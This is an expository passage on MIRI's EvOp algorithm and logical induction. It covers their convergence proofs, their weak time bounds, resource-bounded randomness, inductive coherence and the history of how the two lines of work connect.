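Suppose fⱼ differs from f_z by at least some fixed amount δ infinitely often. If m is large enough that 1/m is less than δ, testseq always finds another disagreement to test. Since f_z's predictions all receive answers, the number of tests goes to infinity.

On every test the forecasts are more than 1/m apart, so by strong convexity fⱼ's expected extra loss is at least ρ/(2m²). The handicap subtracts ε times that amount, which leaves a positive expected loss because ε is less than 1. By Lemma 3, the probability that fⱼ's relscore is below tρ(1 − ε)/(8m²) after t tests falls exponentially with t. With probability 1, the relscore therefore stays above this bound from some point on and goes to infinity.

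A forecaster can still make any prediction while a test is pending. But a test becomes pending only after the forecaster disagrees on a prediction that counts toward its score, and if it does so infinitely often, its score goes to infinity.

#### Putting the lemmas together

By Lemma 1, the score of f_z never goes above some number B. Since maxscore(i) is at least i − 1, only forecasters up to about the B-th place on the list can ever have a score that low. This leaves finitely many candidates, and each of them falls under one of three cases:

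- Its predictions converge to those of f_z wherever both predict.
- It shares only finitely many predictions with f_z, so after some point it abstains whenever f_z predicts.
- It keeps disagreeing with f_z by some fixed amount, in which case Lemma 2 sends its score past B.

After a while, whenever f_z makes a prediction, EvOp copies either f_z or a forecaster whose predictions converge to f_z's. EvOp may keep switching between such forecasters forever, but its predictions still converge to f_z's. Because the loss function is Lipschitz, EvOp's losses converge to f_z's as well.

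### How long it takes

Theorem 1 gives no bound on how long convergence takes. To get one, Garrabrant and colleagues also assume that F is finite, that every forecaster always makes a prediction, and that each of the others keeps disagreeing with the optimal one. Let g(n) be a round by which the answer to prediction n has arrived. Let h(n) be a round by which every other forecaster has differed from the optimal one by more than 1/m at least once since round n.

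If a test starts in round n, its answer arrives by round g(n), and the next test starts by round h(g(n)). Completing t tests therefore takes at most the number of rounds given by applying g and then h, t times over, starting from 1. By Theorem 2, EvOp copies the optimal forecaster in every later round, except with probability p, once t reaches a number that grows in proportion to log(1/p). (The theorem as printed has log p, which is negative, but the proof makes the meaning clear.)

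For the three coin forecasters, with m = 3 and ε = 1/2, the formula in the proof requires about 6,950 tests to reduce the chance of failure to 1%. Each further tenfold reduction in the chance of failure adds about 1,330 tests. If every answer came one round after its prediction, 6,950 tests would take about 14,000 rounds. On the repeated coin, each test takes ten times as long as the one before, so the guarantee begins after roughly 10^6,950 predictions.

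Most of that comes from looseness in the proof. For these particular forecasters, a normal approximation suggests that little more than a hundred tests would give 99% certainty. But testing them on a hundred coins would still take about 10^99 predictions, so a tighter proof would not make EvOp usable here. Before it converges, EvOp can also incur up to the maximum loss on every prediction, and the paper bounds the total only by that maximum times the number of rounds.

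Theorem 2 gives no bound for programs in general, because some programs never halt and so no finite g exists. Garrabrant and colleagues note that much better bounds are possible under simplifying assumptions, such as delays with a finite average, but they did not know which assumptions would suit the problem.

Regret guarantees are explicit by comparison. *Strongly Adaptive Online Learning with Time-Varying Movement Costs* (2026), for example, bounds regret on every interval of rounds by a quantity that grows with the square root of the total delay in that interval. The bound doesn't require an optimal forecaster, and it holds even against a benchmark that changes over time. On the repeated coin, though, this bound is no more useful than the others based on total delay. EvOp's guarantee covers that case, but only in the limit.

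### Where the guarantee stops

MIRI announced that the algorithm eventually gives the right probabilities on "every predictable subsequence of observations", in a specific technical sense. A subsequence counts as predictable in this sense only if F contains a forecaster that is Bayes-optimal both there and everywhere else it makes predictions. A forecaster that is perfect on the digits of π but makes poor guesses about halting programs does not qualify, because EvOp may test it on the poor guesses. It would qualify if it abstained on the halting programs.

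Comparisons can also stall when an outcome never arrives. If two forecasters disagree about a program that runs forever, testseq waits forever, and their relscore at that threshold stops changing. This can't happen in a comparison with a Bayes-optimal forecaster, since by definition it predicts only outcomes that are almost surely revealed. But a single non-halting program can stall the comparison between two ordinary forecasters, even if one is much better than the other on everything that follows.

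When F has no optimal forecaster, EvOp can settle on the worse of two candidates. Suppose the list for the repeated coin has only two forecasters. The steady one always gives heads a probability of 0.2, while the erratic one gives 0.5 for the first two copies of each coin and 0 for the rest. EvOp tests them on the second copy of each coin, because the answer to the previous coin arrives during the first. On that second copy, the erratic forecaster has an expected loss of 0.25 and the steady one 0.34, so the erratic one does better on average and EvOp ends up copying it permanently. While EvOp waits for each answer, the erratic forecaster gives heads a probability of 0 on thousands or millions of copies, with an expected loss of 0.5 on each, but EvOp doesn't count these losses.

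Adding a forecaster that always gives 0.5 would fix this. It agrees with the erratic forecaster on the first two copies, so EvOp compares them on the third, where the erratic one predicts 0 and does worse by 0.25 on average. Theorem 1 applies again, and EvOp converges to 0.5. But someone predicting large computations can't be sure the list includes the optimal forecaster. Garrabrant and colleagues left for future research the problem of converging to the best forecaster available, optimal or not.

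## From random outcomes to logic, and to logical inductors

EvOp's guarantee covers the outcomes of a random process, but the digits of π are fixed. To connect the two cases, Garrabrant and colleagues turned to algorithmic randomness, the study of when a single fixed sequence of bits counts as random. Under Per Martin-Löf's 1966 definition, a sequence is random if it has every property that a program can check and that coin tosses have with probability 1. For example, with probability 1, half of all coin tosses come up heads in the long run, so a sequence in which 60% of the bits are 1s is not random.

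A check for randomness uses a series of sets of sequences, each less probable than the one before, with probabilities that shrink to zero at a known rate. Whenever a sequence belongs to one of these sets, a program must be able to confirm it in finite time. A sequence that belongs to all of the sets is not random.

The two lemmas behind EvOp fit this pattern. The score of a Bayes-optimal forecaster almost surely stays bounded (Lemma 1). The probability that the score ever passes λ shrinks exponentially as λ grows, and a program that tracks the scores can detect when this happens. A sequence on which the score passes every λ is therefore not random. A similar argument works for Lemma 2, where a forecaster's score goes to infinity if the forecaster keeps disagreeing with the optimal one. If the forecasters are computable, both lemmas hold and EvOp converges on every Martin-Löf random sequence.

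The standard example is Chaitin's Ω, the probability that a universal computer halts when it runs a random program. Its binary digits are Martin-Löf random, so EvOp would converge to optimal predictions of them. But Ω has no computable patterns, so the optimal prediction is 50% for every digit. Garrabrant and colleagues admit that this doesn't help predict large computations with efficient forecasters. The definition also excludes the sequences they cared about, because no computable sequence is Martin-Löf random. The digits of π, for example, don't qualify because a program can compute all of them.

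### Randomness for forecasters short of time

Garrabrant and colleagues needed a definition under which a digit of π can count as random for a forecaster that lacks the time to compute it. They knew of no satisfactory one, but described an obvious candidate. A sequence would be random relative to a class of forecasters if it had every probability-1 property that some forecaster in the class could check. A rival that kept beating the optimal forecaster would then show that the sequence lacked one of these properties, so the two lemmas should still hold. They took this as strong reason to expect EvOp to work on such sequences, but left the formal definition open.

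Similar definitions already existed, although the EvOp paper cites none of them. Ko wrote about infinite pseudorandom sequences in 1986, and Lutz later built a theory of resource-bounded measure from betting strategies, as *Counting Martingales for Measure and Dimension in Complexity Classes* (2025) recounts. The basic object is a martingale, a function d that gives a bettor's capital after each string of bits w. The odds are fair, so

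d(w) = (d(w0) + d(w1)) / 2.

A martingale succeeds on a sequence if its capital grows without bound. *Polynomial-Time Random Oracles and Separating Complexity Classes* (2018) defines a sequence as random for a given resource limit if no martingale computable within that limit succeeds on it. A determined sequence can count as random under this definition if computing it takes too long.

This definition seems to capture most of what Garrabrant and colleagues were looking for, but it does not allow for delay. The capital d(w) can depend on every bit so far, so the bettor learns each bit before betting on the next. On the repeated coin, a bettor could look at the first copy of the fourth coin and then stake everything on each of the other 999, doubling the money each time. So the sequence fails the definition, even though a forecaster predicting all 1,000 copies in advance can do no better than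 50%. A suitable definition would have to allow bets that are not settled immediately.

Time limits also affect whether one sequence helps predict another. Without them, if B is random and A is random relative to B, then B is also random relative to A. *On Resource-bounded versions of the van Lambalgen theorem* (2017) shows that this symmetry fails for time-bounded martingales. A bettor may be able to use B to predict A but not A to predict B, because the bettor doesn't have time to reach the relevant position in A.

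### Frequencies and logical relations

Garrabrant and colleagues saw another problem with EvOp that a better definition of randomness would not fix. Its probabilities for "this computation will halt and output 1" and "this computation will not halt, or will output something else" should sum to roughly 1, but the researchers had no reason to expect that they would.

When MIRI announced the EvOp paper on 21 April 2016, it came with a second paper about this gap. Soares described the pair as splitting logical uncertainty into two subproblems, each solved separately. The second paper became known as "Inductive Coherence", but an earlier version has a different title: Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016), in *Uniform Coherence*, consider a machine that revises its probabilities for all sentences in a series of iterations. They call it uniformly (later inductively) coherent if it meets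 three conditions:

- The probability of a contradiction goes to 0.
- If each sentence in a sequence provably implies the next, the probability that the machine gives the nth sentence on iteration n converges.
- If exactly one of three sentences is provably true for each n, the probabilities that it gives the nth three on iteration n have a sum that converges to 1.

The last two conditions apply only to sequences that a program can write out in polynomial time, but the proofs can be far longer. Suppose the nth three sentences are "program n outputs an odd number", "program n outputs an even number" and "program n does neither". An inductively coherent machine gives them probabilities that sum to nearly 1 once n is large, however long the programs run. (The iteration itself can take exponential time or worse, so this is not a claim about efficiency.)

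But probabilities can respect logical relations and still get frequencies wrong. A machine could give "the 10^n-th digit of π is a 7" a probability of 91% and each of the other nine digits 1%. These sum to 1, but the 7 should get about 10%. EvOp is designed to learn that kind of frequency from earlier cases, but it treats "the digit is a 7" and "the digit is not a 7" as unrelated outcomes.

According to Soares, the methods for one subproblem did not seem to help with the other, and the two solutions looked hard to reconcile. The post ended with the question of whether a single algorithm could have both properties.

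### Prices and unsettled bets

*Logical Induction*, which followed in September 2016, answered yes. It is still a standard reference. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, presents it as one way to assign probabilities to statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved.

Garrabrant and Benson-Tilsen treat probabilities as prices. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 30 cents means a probability of 30%. Each day, a slow "deductive process" adds to a list of proved theorems. A trader is a rule that produces a trading strategy for each day n, in time polynomial in n. The strategy gives the number of shares to buy or sell as a continuous function of the prices. Continuity guarantees that suitable prices exist, even for a sentence such as "the price of this sentence is below 50 cents today".

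A market is a logical inductor if no such trader can exploit it. To define exploitation, Garrabrant and Benson-Tilsen value a trader's holdings in every "plausible" world, meaning every assignment of truth values consistent with the theorems proved so far. A trader exploits the market if these valuations never fall below some fixed limit but have no upper limit.

For example, suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof comes on day 10, the trader's value in the worst plausible world never falls below −$5. Once the proof arrives, every share is worth $1 in every plausible world, and the trader gains 50 cents a day forever.

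This way of valuing open bets removes the advantage that gamblers had on the repeated coin. Suppose every copy costs 50 cents and a trader buys heads each time. Even if the first four coins all land heads, the trader has won only $555.50 and must spend $5,000 on the fifth before seeing how it lands. In one plausible world, it lands tails and the trader loses the full $5,000. The next coin costs $50,000, and the stakes keep growing, so the trader's worst-case value has no lower limit and the trader does not exploit the market, however lucky it is. To exploit the market, a trader has to limit the bets it has open at any time, much as EvOp limits each comparison to one pending test.

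### Two conditions on feedback

Garrabrant and Benson-Tilsen list learning statistical patterns among the things a good reasoner should do, and cite the EvOp paper and the paper on the Benford test as two earlier attempts to state this formally. They also give a logical version of the repeated coin, a sequence called "clusters". It has runs of length 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and every sentence in the k-th run is the claim that the Ack(k, k)-th digit of π is even. Ack is the Ackermann function, which grows extremely fast.

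If nobody can predict these digits, the right price is 50 cents. But if the fourth run is true, at least 90% of the first 1,111 sentences are true. If the fifth run is then false, at most 10% of the first 11,111 sentences are true. A market with the right prices therefore looks badly calibrated most of the time. On sequences like this, their general theorem guarantees only that the average error repeatedly returns close to zero.

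Theorem 4.3.8 guarantees more on subsequences with good feedback. If a program has time to compute each answer before the next prediction is due, the average gap between price and truth converges to zero. This condition is very close to EvOp's definition of an independent subsequence, except that EvOp's definition requires an observation to have revealed the answer, while here it is enough that the answer could have been computed in time.

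On clusters, this condition leaves very few sentences to check. In the usual version of the Ackermann function, Ack(4, 4) is three less than a tower of exponents made of seven 2s, and known methods take at least about that many steps to compute the Ack(4, 4)th digit of π. After picking a sentence from the fourth run, which ends at position 1,111, one would have to skip to roughly position Ack(4, 4) for the next.

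The theorem is also about averages, so it doesn't establish whether the price of any one sentence is reasonable. To cover individual prices, Garrabrant and Benson-Tilsen define pseudorandomness relative to the market. A sequence is pseudorandom with frequency p if the weighted share of true sentences converges to p under every allowed weighting. The weights must lie between 0 and 1, have an infinite sum, and come from a quick rule that can use the market's prices. Clusters doesn't meet this definition because its share of true sentences never converges, even with equal weights.

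They therefore restrict the weightings to "patient" ones. A weighting is patient if, for some function f that maps each day n to a later day f(n), the total weight between those days stays below a fixed constant. If the days from n to f(n) are enough to span a run, a patient weighting might put a weight of 1 on one of the 10,000 sentences in the fifth run, or 1/10,000 on each of them, but it can't count the same digit 10,000 times. If the digits' parities behave like fair coin tosses, the weighted share of true sentences then converges to 1/2. By Theorem 4.4.5, the price of the nth sentence on day n also converges to 1/2.

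Without patience, the proof for ordinary pseudorandom sequences shows how the market learns a frequency. If prices keep falling more than ε below the true frequency p, a trader can buy whenever they do, while holding at most one share in total of sentences that may still be undecided. Open bets can cost it at most $1. Its value in every plausible world is eventually at least

−1 + (ε/4) × (number of shares bought),

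which has no upper limit. Since no trader can exploit a logical inductor, prices can't keep falling that far below p. (A seller enforces the same limit from above.) EvOp's comparisons use the same kind of restraint, although this trader can divide its one open share among several sentences.

### What traders add

A trader can correct an error without knowing which sentences are true, whereas EvOp's experts have to make predictions. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, and the market prices the three possibilities at 50, 40 and 30 cents. A trader can sell one share of each for $1.20. Once the deductive process has ruled out every world except those where exactly one is true, the trader owes $1 and keeps 20 cents. Until then, there may be a plausible world in which all three shares pay out and the trader loses $1.80, so the trader has to limit its open trades here too.

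If such errors kept occurring, this trader would exploit the market. So a logical inductor learns to make the probabilities sum to nearly 1, often well before anyone can run the program. Garrabrant and Benson-Tilsen show that their criterion implies inductive coherence and is much stronger. It covers both subproblems from the April announcement and applies directly to mathematical sentences instead of random outcomes. However, the frequency theorems still assume, rather than prove, that the digits of π are pseudorandom relative to the market.

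### How far one paper led to the other

MIRI published solutions to separate parts of the problem in April 2016 and a combined solution by September, but *History of the Development of Logical Induction* dates the combined solution to February. A month after starting on the write-up that became the EvOp paper, Garrabrant noticed that the Benford test and coherence in the limit were both special cases of the property that no gambler with finite starting wealth who sees the probabilities each day can make unlimited returns. Taylor pointed out that continuous betting strategies would help, and the same day the two of them showed that a market with the required properties exists.

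The central idea of logical induction came roughly two months before MIRI publicly asked whether one algorithm could do both jobs. Garrabrant wrote that the group spent much of the following six months unsure whether to publish it.

The published EvOp paper therefore can't have prompted the discovery, though the research behind it may have helped. The Benford test was one of the two goals that the new criterion unified, and Garrabrant describes the sleeping-experts algorithm of November 2015 as close to what goes on in logical induction. In the account, EvOp's own scoring method gets no credit for the discovery. When a reader asked about the influence of Dutch-book theorems, which concern sets of bets that guarantee a loss, someone guessed in reply that they were between "very" and "crucially" important. The EvOp paper's clearest influence is in the patience condition.

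### Still no useful speed

Logical inductors are no more practical than EvOp. Garrabrant and Benson-Tilsen prove that no computable function bounds how long an inductor takes to give each provable sentence a probability close to 1. Such a function could be used to decide whether any sentence is provable. One would search for a proof and, in parallel, for a day on which the sentence's probability was lower than the function allowed for a theorem. One of the searches would always succeed, because the probability an inductor gives an unprovable sentence converges to something below 1. But no program can decide provability in general, so the function can't exist.

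One critic objected that the criterion guarantees nothing about performance in any finite time. The algorithm works through an infinite list of traders, and the k-th makes no trades before day k. Cutting the list off at a large enough number would break the theorems without changing any output produced in our lifetimes. The reply was that no learner can learn every pattern equally quickly. A Bayesian reasoner also takes longer to reach a hypothesis with a low prior probability, and a shortened list would still protect the market against the traders left on it.

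The construction gives a finite but very weak bound for each trader. The algorithm runs copies of every trader with different budgets, and scales down any trade that could push a copy's total losses past its budget in a plausible world. It gives the k-th trader's copy with a budget of b dollars a weight of 2^−(k+b), then chooses prices at which the weighted combination can never gain more than $1 in total. Since the other copies' weighted losses total at most $2, this copy can never be more than 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars ahead.

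Suppose the tenth trader on the list has a budget of $10 and notices a price of 40 cents that should be 50. Under the bound, it can win about $3.1 million, which would take roughly 31 million settled bets at an average profit of 10 cents. If each answer took ten times as long as the one before, settling that many bets would take about 10^31,000,000 days. The market might correct itself much sooner, but this bound doesn't guarantee it.

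A month before *Logical Induction*, Kosoy (2016), in *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators*, proposed an approach that avoids the waiting. Given a probability distribution over instances of a problem, the goal is to find a polynomial-time estimator whose average squared error no other polynomial-time estimator can beat by more than a negligible amount. Kosoy proved that such estimators exist in several settings and behave in many ways like ordinary probabilities. A related version also passes a form of the Benford test, giving nearly the right constant frequency where no efficient method can find a further pattern. The approach does not need a Bayes-optimal expert, because it compares estimators with the best efficient estimator rather than the true probability. Unlike EvOp and logical inductors, however, it requires a distribution over problems.
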